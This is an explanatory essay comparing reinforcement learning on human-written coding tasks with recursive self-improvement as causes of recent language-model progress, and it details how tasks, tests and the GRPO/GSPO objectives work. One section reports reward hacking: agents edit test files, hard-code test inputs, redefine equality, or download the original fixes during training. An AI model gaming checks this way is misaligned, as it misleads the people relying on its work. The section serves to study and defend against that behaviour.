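# Reinforcement learning on coding and planning tasks versus self-improvement as explanations of recent language model progress

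## The competing explanations of recent progress

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce prose, mathematics or working software on request. These models have recently become much better at programming and at tasks that take many steps. According to the June 2026 article *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its programming tool Claude Code solved fewer than 20 percent of open-ended coding problems in September 2025 and 76 percent in May 2026. The figures are the company's own, and a language model sorted the problems by type, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

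People disagree about what is behind gains like these. One explanation is that developers have learned to train models on tasks that a computer can grade. Someone writes a programming exercise and a set of tests, the model attempts the exercise many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The other explanation is that AI systems have begun to improve AI, by teaching themselves or by doing part of the research at the companies that build them. Each improvement may help them make the next, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Progress that depends on people writing exercises can go only as fast as they write them, and it may stay within the kinds of work that a computer can grade. Recursive self-improvement would not necessarily have these limits.

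The argument became public in June 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude now wrote about 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, and suggested that the trend led towards systems that design and refine themselves. OpenAI wrote that it also saw early signs of recursive self-improvement. Sceptics answered that carrying out an engineer's request falls far short of running the whole enterprise. In November, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argued that training on automatically checkable tasks accounts for much of the gain in coding and mathematics, and that this gain does not imply that models are acquiring whatever else they would need to improve themselves. The piece was partly a response to an assessment that month by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which attributed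 much of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance.

Some of this disagreement is about what "self-improvement" means. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the term applied to everything from a model correcting its own draft to a system that conducts AI research. It therefore helps to distinguish the mechanisms first.

### How developers build a model

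Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next fragment in vast amounts of text and code, and its internal numbers (its weights) are adjusted when the prediction is off. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They often start by training it to imitate good answers written by people. Then they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score (the reward) for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL requires a way to recognise a correct solution, but nobody has to show the model one.

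The reward in reinforcement learning can come from a model trained on human rankings or from a program. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes the older method, in which human annotators rank several answers to the same question and developers train a second model to predict those rankings and score new answers. The newer method replaces the second model with a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes. For the DeepSeek-R1 models, which made this method widely known, a compiler could run the model's answer to a programming problem against test cases fixed beforehand. No person judges the individual attempt, but people wrote the tests, and in that sense the feedback comes from people as much as a ranking does.

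An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reads files or tool output, takes an action, looks again, and continues until some stopping point. The software that runs this loop is the harness, which Chen and colleagues define as everything around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. An environment is a task together with its files, tools and grading checks. A typical coding environment might contain a program with a known bug, a terminal for running commands, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. An agent can improve because its model or its harness has changed, and the harness is ordinary code that the agent itself may be able to edit.

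### Three processes that share a name

With these parts in view, three quite different processes can produce a better model.

In *RL on human-written tasks*, people choose the exercises and write the tests or grading rules, so they decide in advance what counts as success. The process can look like self-teaching because the model generates every attempt itself, often many thousands of them.

In *self-training*, the model does some of the work that people used to do, such as inventing exercises, writing the answers it later learns from, or grading its own work. The Chinese explainer *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?") (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) points out that a model that writes its own exercises has changed what it learns but not how it learns. It is still trained by a procedure that people designed.

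In *AI-assisted research*, an AI system does part of the work that leads to the next model. It writes training software, runs experiments, speeds up a calculation, or builds environments. The system that does the work may be a different model from the one that benefits.

| Process | Who supplies the tasks | Who supplies the reward | Who supplies the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on human-written tasks | People | People, through tests, grading rules or preference judgements | People |
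| Self-training | The model, wholly or in part | The model, or an outside check such as running the code | People |
| AI-assisted research | People, AI systems or both | People, AI systems or both | People and AI systems together |

Real projects can fit more than one row. If a company has a model draft ten thousand exercises and engineers throw out the bad ones, the tasks come from both the model and the engineers. Projects also differ in who approves changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish arrangements in which a person reviews every change, those in which an automatic signal decides and people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey belongs to the second group. "The AI improved itself" therefore usually describes a process in which people set the objective and could reject the result.

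### What makes improvement recursive

An AI system's participation is not enough to make any of the three processes recursive. The additional condition goes back to an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

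In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the key step in the argument. In his reconstruction, people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are and better at designing machines. This machine can therefore design one more intelligent than the best that people could design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to the new machine.

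The step requires each gain in intelligence to bring a sufficiently large gain in the ability to design. Chalmers assumes that the gain in design ability is at least proportionate to the gain in intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this assumption has much support, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the idea in the 2000s under the name "seed AI", made a gain in design ability part of his definition. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he reserved the term for self-improvement that increases the capacity to improve, as opposed to performance on tasks.

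Strictly defined, recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement, not just better at other tasks.

A coding agent can get better at repairing bugs without getting better at improving other agents. Suppose its first version repairs 40 of 100 bugs in a test set and its second repairs 60. That improvement may be very valuable. Suppose each version then separately revises the same third agent, with the same computing budget and with tests that neither has seen. If the first version's revisions let the third agent repair five more bugs and the second's let it repair eight more, the second version is better at improving agents as well as at repairing bugs. If both versions' revisions add five, the second version's greater skill at repairing bugs gives it no advantage in the next round of improvement.

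The second test is still needed because finding a bug that someone has already isolated with a failing test is a different skill from working out which change to an agent would help it on problems nobody has posed yet. One skill can improve without the other, although revising an agent is itself a programming job and a better programmer may do it better.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, draw the line more formally. They divide a learning system into three parts. The policy *h* is what the system does when it works on a task. The inductive bias *B* is the set of choices that govern how it learns, such as which examples go into training. The update function *U* is the procedure that revises those choices. In ordinary RL only *h* changes, and people fix the rest. In RSI, each cycle *t* also includes the step

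(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

where *F* is feedback on how the system and its earlier attempts at improvement have performed. *U* stands on both sides of the equation. The procedure for making improvements takes in evidence and puts out, among other things, its own replacement.

Their example is also a coding agent, one that often submits repairs without testing them. It could change *h* by adding a standing instruction to run the tests before submitting. It could change *B* by altering the rule that selects its training examples, so that future versions train on more corrected cases of this mistake. Or it could replace the procedure that produces such selection rules, for example by searching among several candidate rules instead of adjusting a single one, and keep using the new procedure in later cycles. Only this last change alters *U* and meets their definition. To show that it helped,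 an experimenter would have to compare the new procedure with the unchanged old one under similar conditions.

Other writers define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) counts any process in which AI aids AI research and the resulting systems aid it still more. It uses "self" to describe the structure of this process and does not claim that a single entity persists throughout. Chen and colleagues describe a more radical form, "open-ended RSI", which requires that no fixed outside standard remain for judging the results. They would presumably class Pu and colleagues' recursive agent as bounded, because people set its acceptance criteria. Given these different definitions, two experts can disagree about whether a system is RSI even if they agree on every fact about it.

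Under the strict definition, a process counts as self-improvement if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This does not require a single program rewriting its own code, although popular accounts often picture one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automatic graders and computers.

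Recursion also does not guarantee an explosion, because the easy improvements tend to come first. A new version can be better at making improvements than its predecessor in a fair comparison and still achieve less, because the remaining improvements are harder. If the first round brings a gain of 20 percent and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before, performance levels off about 46 percent above its starting point.

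### How one process feeds another

The two explanations compete, but the processes they describe can happen at the same time, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks can teach a model skills that self-improvement requires. AI research consists largely of programming, so a model that has learned from human-written exercises to read unfamiliar code, change it, run it and respond to the errors has learned much of what an assistant in an AI laboratory needs.

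In an interview for 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), Qu Ao, a former ByteDance researcher, says that strong coding ability and better handling of long tasks turned self-improvement from a concept into an engineering problem, because an agent could now go through many rounds of editing and testing on its own. He also thinks that only partial self-improvement loops run today.

RL on human-written tasks may be the immediate cause of a model's coding skill, and AI-assisted research may help explain why that training arrived early or worked well. For example, an agent might have built half the training environments. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same model. The answerable questions are how much each process contributed and whether the contribution of AI systems grows from one generation to the next, though the second is harder to settle. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes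 Iron* notes that technologies have long been used in their own production, as iron tools were in making iron, with people still deciding what to make.

### What each explanation predicts

If RL on human-written tasks produced most of the recent progress, the gains should be largest where a program can check the answer and smaller where quality is a matter of judgement. They should also grow with the amount of RL and the supply of new environments. Applying the RL training to a base model (the model before the RL run) should reproduce most of the improvement. This explanation does not require progress to be self-accelerating.

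Self-training would produce a profile of abilities similar to that from reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. A model that is very good at programming and ordinary at everything else therefore fits both explanations. An experiment on the supply of tasks would separate them. If people stop adding tasks and the model keeps improving on independent tests over many rounds of writing its own, then self-training is contributing something that human-written tasks did not.

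If AI-assisted research explains recent progress, a laboratory as a whole should progress faster than growth in computing power, staff and spending can account for, and its progress would slow if the researchers lost their AI tools. Faster work by individuals is not sufficient evidence, since an engineer who writes code twice as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish. The share of code that models write is even weaker evidence, because a laboratory could reach 100 percent without its models improving any sooner.

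The prediction for recursion is narrower. With resources held fixed, each generation should be better than the previous one at producing the next improvement, in a comparison like the one between the two coding agents. Zhao Zhimin, in 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), places this result third of four levels. The two lower levels are improvements that last beyond a single session and loops that run without help inside fixed limits. The highest is gains that hold up on unfamiliar tasks and remain under control. In September 2026 he judged that the two lower levels had appeared but that public evidence for the third was insufficient. Public evidence is limited because the most advanced work goes on inside a few companies, and Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders can observe only what those companies choose to publish.

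## How people write the tasks, tests and comments that guide training

Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks starts with a person deciding what a good attempt looks like. That person can pick the better of two answers, explain in writing what went wrong, or write a test that a computer runs. These kinds of feedback differ in how much information they give the model and how much human time they take. Someone has to write a new comment for each attempt, whereas a test, once written, can grade every attempt the developer runs, which is probably the main reason tests matter so much in training coding models.

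### Preferences and written comments

A preference judgement is quick to give but contains little information, because it doesn't show which line of the worse answer was at fault. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) says such judgements work well in dialogue and summarisation, where people's preferences are hard to turn into explicit rules. They suit programming less well, because someone comparing two programs by eye can easily prefer the tidier one and miss that it crashes on an empty list.

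A model can also do the judging. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes this approach for a coding model. The developers sample several answers to each request and have a judging model compare every possible pair, using a checklist that includes accuracy, usefulness and style. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would be tedious for a person to compare. The developers then train on the ranked answers. People still choose the judge's criteria, but they no longer look at each answer.

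Written comments carry much more information, and researchers were using them to train code models before RL became standard for coding. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used a model with 6.1 billion parameters and 974 short Python exercises for beginners. The model wrote 30 programs for each exercise, and for 321 exercises none of them worked. Paid annotators took one failed program per exercise, explained in plain English what was wrong, and repaired it with as few edits as possible. One exercise asked for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program added up the three lowest numbers of any sign, and the annotator commented that it needed to ignore negatives and zero.

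The researchers used 44 of these examples to train a copy of the model to repair programs using comments. Given the comments on 128 other exercises, the copy produced at least one working program for 78 of them (61 percent). The researchers then trained the original model on one working repair for each of those 78 exercises. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rose from 26 to 36 percent on 100 test exercises.

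Training on the annotators' own repairs instead gave 33 percent, which is too close to 36 to mean much with 100 exercises. The result was clearly worse, between 19 and 25 percent, when InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote both the comments and the repairs. In a sample of 50 comments from each source, the human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and the model's addressed 1.1. Some of the model's comments contained only praise for a broken program. The training was imitation of good examples, not RL, and the repairs to imitate were selected using unit tests. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues also expected the advantage of human comments to shrink as models improved.

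By 2026, researchers were studying RL from text feedback supplied by models or programs. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to improve its first answer, since users want a good answer before anyone has commented on it. The model attempts a task, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes a good second answer more likely as a response to the original question alone, so the model should eventually manage without the critique. Ordinary RL on both attempts improved the second answer but did little for the first.

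On one kind of logic puzzle, a model that initially solved 6 percent reached 37 percent with RL on scores alone and 80 percent with this method. A variant that also trains the model to predict the critique reached 88 percent. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller, from 53 percent with scores alone to 55 or 57 percent in one comparison. Results got worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a bare statement that the answer was right or wrong, so the content of the comments mattered. But a far larger model wrote those comments in place of a person, and some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. The experiments included no coding tasks.

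For code, a computer can supply a useful comment by running the program. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the feedback can be an error message reporting a division by zero on line 73, together with the input that caused it. The model rereads its attempt alongside the message, and training adjusts the model at the points where it would now have written something else. On a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way reached 48.8 percent, against 41.2 percent for a strong method that used only the score, and it needed a quarter as many attempts to match that method's final result. Nobody has to write the message, but someone or something still has to supply the inputs that expose the error.

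Detailed feedback can also mislead models. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language feedback, warns that models may learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one.

### Tests, grading programs and rubrics

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The example given with the exercise about the three lowest positive numbers can serve as a test: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, the answer must be 37. The faulty program passes this test because every number in the list is positive. Only a list with a zero or a negative number would expose the mistake, so the test's author has to think of that case beforehand.

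Many tasks cannot be graded by checking the output of one function, so people write larger grading programs for them. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe 700 such tasks from Surge AI, the data company where they work. In each task, an agent is given a working computer environment and must produce a concrete result. When the agent finishes, a program written by an expert inspects the state of the machine and scores it on several criteria. If the task is to repair a web server, the program might fetch a page, look for errors in the logs and confirm that the server restarts properly. The agent never sees the grading program, so it cannot write code that satisfies only the cases being checked.

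A rubric is a list of criteria for qualities that are hard to test by running code. An expert might require an explanation to mention a particular risk, or a reply to keep to a format the user asked for earlier. The reward can be the share of criteria that the answer meets. Mehta and colleagues trace this approach through earlier work on following instructions and on open-ended reasoning.

At scale, a model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion, so rubric scores depend on both human standards and the model's judgment. The Qwen team uses a similar method to select training examples for web design. A model that can read images checks screenshots of each page against a list of criteria covering layout and completeness, and automated clicks then test whether the buttons and forms work.

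### How a repository task is built

Coding agents mostly work on large existing programs, so their training tasks need to involve such programs too. The usual format comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 set of evaluation problems drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines one of these problems in detail. It concerns a function in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, that looks for whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division by *p*. A user had reported that the function missed zero in cases where it was a correct solution. Turning that report into a task takes four steps.

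1. The builder fixes the repository at one commit, a saved version of all its files, from just before the developers repaired the function. Every attempt starts from this version, with the software needed to run it already in place. The builder also removes later history, since an agent could otherwise look up the repair.
2. The user's report becomes the change request.
3. The builder adds tests of the requested behaviour. One might call the function with the numbers from the report and check that zero is among the answers. These tests must fail on the old version and pass once the developers' repair is in place, or they do not measure the change. Their usual name is fail-to-pass tests.
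4. The builder adds tests of existing behaviour, which must pass both before and after the repair. These pass-to-pass tests catch an agent that makes zero appear by breaking some other case.

The agent can see the repository and the change request, and it can run code, but it can't see the developers' fix or the tests of the requested behaviour. Tests of existing behaviour often come from the project's own test suite, so the agent may be able to find and run them. To check whether its change meets the request, it has to write its own tests. In SWE-bench, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test of both kinds, while a training score can give partial credit.

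Mehta and colleagues also trained on 1,000 repository tasks in this format that experts had written from scratch. The main difference is in the change request. A bug report on a public project can leave a lot out because its readers already know the code. The experts specified edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and what must stay unchanged, so that each requirement corresponds to one or more checks. In about half the tasks, the expert also wrote hidden tests of existing behaviour.

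One evaluation task had 20 requirements and 137 tests of the new behaviour. A model built nearly all of it but defined two functions separately instead of attaching them to a particular object, and it failed 16 tests. That result was fair because the request specified where the functions belonged.

### Experts, public repositories and synthetic tasks

Writing such tasks from scratch is slow, but they can also be taken from work that programmers have already done. Public repositories contain many pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a change and often adds tests for it. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym are large collections of training environments built from real repositories, and the Qwen team drew on the first two in its training.

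The team also collected pull requests itself. It split each into the faulty code, the fix and the tests, and had an agent build a working environment. Some agents wrote checks that looked plausible but did not actually distinguish faulty code from repaired code. The team added a way to detect such checks automatically, trained a dedicated model to build environments, and had another agent discard ambiguous tasks and tests that did not match the request.

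Another way to obtain a task is to break a program that works. The Qwen team used models and fixed rules to insert bugs into existing projects. The team kept a bug only if it made the project's tests fail and removing it made them pass again, then generated a description of the problem. This produced about 800,000 tasks. For shorter exercises, the team also used models to write several candidate tests and kept those that agreed best with a majority of independently written solutions, with no human annotation. This works unless most of the solutions share the same mistake.

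| Source of tasks | What people contribute | What models and programs contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts (Surge AI) | The request, the reference repair and the tests or grading program | Running the checks |
| Pull requests (Qwen) | The code, repair and tests, written for the project's own needs | Building the environment and removing bad tasks |
| Inserted bugs (Qwen) | Mostly the original project and its tests | Creating and describing the bug |
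| Synthetic exercises (Qwen) | The design of the process | Writing the exercises, solutions and tests |

Like the tasks in the pull-request row, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym rely on real repositories, although R2E-Gym generates its environments procedurally. SWE-smith is closer to the row for inserted bugs, since the Qwen team extended it to create more of these bugs. In all of these collections, people did much of the work before anyone thought of using it for training.

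The 800,000 inserted bugs are therefore an example of the overlap between human-written tasks and AI-assisted research. People probably wrote most of the tests used to select which bugs to keep, but models did much of the work of turning those bugs into training tasks.

It is hard to tell whether having experts write tasks is worth the effort. Mehta and colleagues report gains on six coding benchmarks from only 1,700 expert-written tasks, but they did a single training run and did not train the same model on mined tasks for comparison. Their employer also supplied the tasks.

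This human work is not cheap. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators an average of $23 for a comment and a repair that together took 27 minutes, or about $51 an hour. Those were beginners' exercises, and a request with 20 requirements and more than a hundred tests must take far longer and needs an experienced engineer.

Reviewing tasks takes time too. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 existing problems. It kept 500 of them, which works out to about ten expert reviews per problem kept.

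### When the tests are wrong

Even so, many faults remained. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty.

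In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One request was for a diagram tool to read type annotations in Python code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the request, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Another 18.8 percent, including the SymPy task, had tests for behaviour that was not in the request. The original SymPy pull request dealt with three separate problems and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one, so an agent can add the missing zero as requested and still fail.

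At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4 percent of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 as broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed over, so there may be more broken ones.

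Other tests in SWE-Bench Pro check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4 percent of tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1 percent. The best published score had reached 80.3 percent, and if 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain part of this. A model may also happen to guess an unstated requirement or remember the original repair from its training data. In the earlier audit, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the repair or the exact wording of at least some tasks, although this was much rarer with SWE-Bench Pro.

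Both audits examined tests used to evaluate models, but mined training tasks come from the same kind of source and probably have similar faults. In evaluation, such faults make scores misleading, and in training they also affect what the model learns. An overly strict test gives a correct solution a low reward, which teaches the model to avoid it, while a weak test rewards unfinished work. OpenAI traces many of the faults to the tests' original purpose, which was to confirm one particular change rather than recognise every acceptable solution. Tests that an expert writes for the task can avoid this problem, but they cost more to produce.

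### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model can also get a good score by exploiting the tests, a behaviour known as reward hacking. This is hard to measure on ordinary tasks, because a model that passes may or may not have done so honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the request. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. Another version keeps the original test alongside the altered one, so no consistent program can pass both. Agents were told to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass required breaking the instructions.

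OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered test and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks with a single altered test. Some models edited the test files, while others wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the required answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

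How often models cheat depends strongly on the setting. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases under loose instructions and 1 percent under strict ones. Letting it abandon a task and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent. These percentages do not measure how often models cheat in normal work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also come from 2025 models that had already finished training, so they cannot establish that RL caused the cheating.

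Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, which supports the common practice of keeping graders out of the agent's sight. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, since agents use visible tests to find their own mistakes. As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but not edit them. This preserved performance on the original tasks, but an agent could still write code for the specific inputs in the tests.

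The Qwen team saw reward hacking develop during RL. It had removed the later history from its repositories, as task builders normally do, but as training went on its agents found new ways to retrieve the original repairs, including downloading them from the public copy of the project. Cutting off the internet was not practical because agents need it to install software and read documentation. The team instead blocked commands that combined a repository's address with a download tool, then read the agents' attempts by hand to check that the cheating had stopped.

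## How a test result changes the model

A language model writes one token, or short fragment of text, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so eight attempts at fixing the same bug can produce eight different results. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities, making the tokens the model produced more or less likely next time.

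### One training step

The run by Mehta and colleagues on expert-written coding tasks is a convenient example because its method is simple. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which anyone can download and which has about a trillion parameters (another word for weights). Each step of the run goes as follows.

1. The training software picks 16 tasks and has the model attempt each one eight times. This gives 128 rollouts, and a single rollout can run to 262,144 tokens.
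2. When a rollout ends, the software runs the task's checks and turns the results into a reward.
3. It compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts at the same task. The difference, after rescaling, is the rollout's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. It does this twice, with 64 rollouts each time, and the adjusted model then attempts the next 16 tasks.

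The whole run took 108 such steps, about one pass through the 1,700 tasks. In step 4, the software skips error messages and other tool output because the model did not write them.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the comparison in step 3 from a second model called a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. Raschka notes that the critic is typically as large as the model in training, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computing. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this by using the other attempts at the same task as the yardstick. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

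Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where mean(R) is the group's average reward and std(R) is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds under pass/fail scoring. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation (dividing by eight) is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. A success gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts succeed. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would get only +1 and each failure −1.

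### Partial credit with a gate

Pass/fail scoring gives a rollout that missed one requirement the same score as one that did nothing. Mehta and colleagues instead set the reward to the share of requested checks that the rollout passes, or to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails. The table applies both scoring methods to an invented group of eight rollouts on a task with 12 requested checks.

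| Rollout | Requested checks passed | Existing behaviour | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Intact | 1 | +2.65 | 1.00 | +1.51 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | Intact | 0 | −0.38 | 0.75 | +0.76 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 6 | Intact | 0 | −0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | One test fails | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.51 |
| 8 | 0 | Intact | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.51 |

Training now makes the model more likely to do what rollouts 2 and 3 did, although neither finished the task. Rollout 7 did everything the request asked for and still ties for last. Without the gate, it would have tied for first, and the model could have learned to add new features even when that breaks old ones. The gate also makes faulty tests more harmful, since a single one can reduce a correct rollout's reward to zero.

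Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in score count as much as a large one. If seven rollouts pass 6 checks and the eighth passes 7, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, just as if the eighth had succeeded outright and the others had failed. This may matter less than it seems, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared this rescaling with two alternatives, one of which does no rescaling, and found similar performance.

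### Tasks that give no signal

When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group changes nothing. Under pass/fail scoring this happens often. Let *q* be the chance that any one rollout succeeds, and treat the rollouts as independent. All *G* succeed with probability q^G, and all *G* fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The group is therefore uninformative with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

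For G = 8 and q = 0.1, 43 percent of groups are uninformative. This rises to 66 percent at q = 0.05 and 92 percent at q = 0.01, so most of the computing time spent on hard tasks, where there is most to learn, is wasted. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 90 percent of the time is also uninformative in 43 percent of groups. At q = 0.5, fewer than 1 percent of groups are uninformative.

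Partial credit can produce an update even when every rollout fails. If rollout 1 in the table had passed 11 checks, pass/fail scoring would have produced eight zeros and no update, while the gated reward would still have given that rollout an advantage of about +1.35. Larger groups also help. With pass/fail scoring and q = 0.05, increasing the group from 8 to 32 rollouts lowers the chance that it produces no update from 66 to 19 percent, but each task then needs four times as many rollouts. When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 and kept the total number of rollouts constant, so that larger groups meant fewer tasks, the results hardly changed.

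They did find it useful to leave uninformative groups out of the average and to stop using any problem once the model solved it at least 90 percent of the time. A whole collection can also become too easy. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that training on a popular set of coding problems improved the Qwen 2.5 models substantially but did little for the newer Qwen 3 models. A harder collection produced gains three times as large within 300 steps, though it was also more carefully filtered, so difficulty may not be the only reason. Problems still become less useful for training as the model improves, and they have to be continually replaced.

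### The clipped objective

In the example run, the first 64 rollouts of a batch come from the current model. By the time the software uses the other 64, the first update has already changed the weights, so those rollouts come from a slightly outdated model. GRPO keeps track of this with a ratio for every token,

wᵢₜ = p_new(token *t* of rollout *i*) / p_old(token *t* of rollout *i*)

where p_old is the probability the token had when the model produced it, given everything before it, and p_new is its probability under the weights now in training. The software then adjusts the weights to increase

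J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ min( wᵢₜAᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout *i*. The two sums average over tokens and then over rollouts. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

For example, suppose the model gave a token from a successful rollout a probability of 0.20. Its advantage is positive, so raising that probability increases J until the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1 + ε. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, set the upper margin to 0.27 in their GRPO runs, which puts the limit at about 0.254. Past that point, the clipped product is the smaller one and stays constant, so raising this token's probability further does not increase J. Similarly, with a lower margin of 0.2, reducing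 the probability of a token from a failed rollout stops increasing J once that probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16. Clipping does not prevent probabilities from moving past these limits, because updates driven by other tokens change the same weights.

Many versions of the objective also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Mehta and colleagues left this penalty out. Li and colleagues did too, and found that removing it and loosening the clipping together kept the model's answers more varied and let it keep improving for longer.

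### One ratio per token or one per rollout

Zheng and colleagues, on the Qwen team, argue that GRPO should not correct for outdated samples token by token. The standard correction reweights many samples and averages them. GRPO has only one sample at each position in the text, so its token ratios add noise instead of correcting, and the noise builds up over long answers. The team saw training runs collapse and could not rescue them by going back to an earlier saved version.

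The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which divide the network into many parts ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. In one Qwen model, roughly 10 percent of the experts used for the same text were different after each update. The probability of a single token can then jump even though the model as a whole has barely changed.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), their alternative and the method Mehta and colleagues used, has one ratio for the entire rollout:

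sᵢ = ( p_new(rollout *i*) / p_old(rollout *i*) )^(1/nᵢ)

The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so sᵢ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective becomes

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min( sᵢAᵢ , clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

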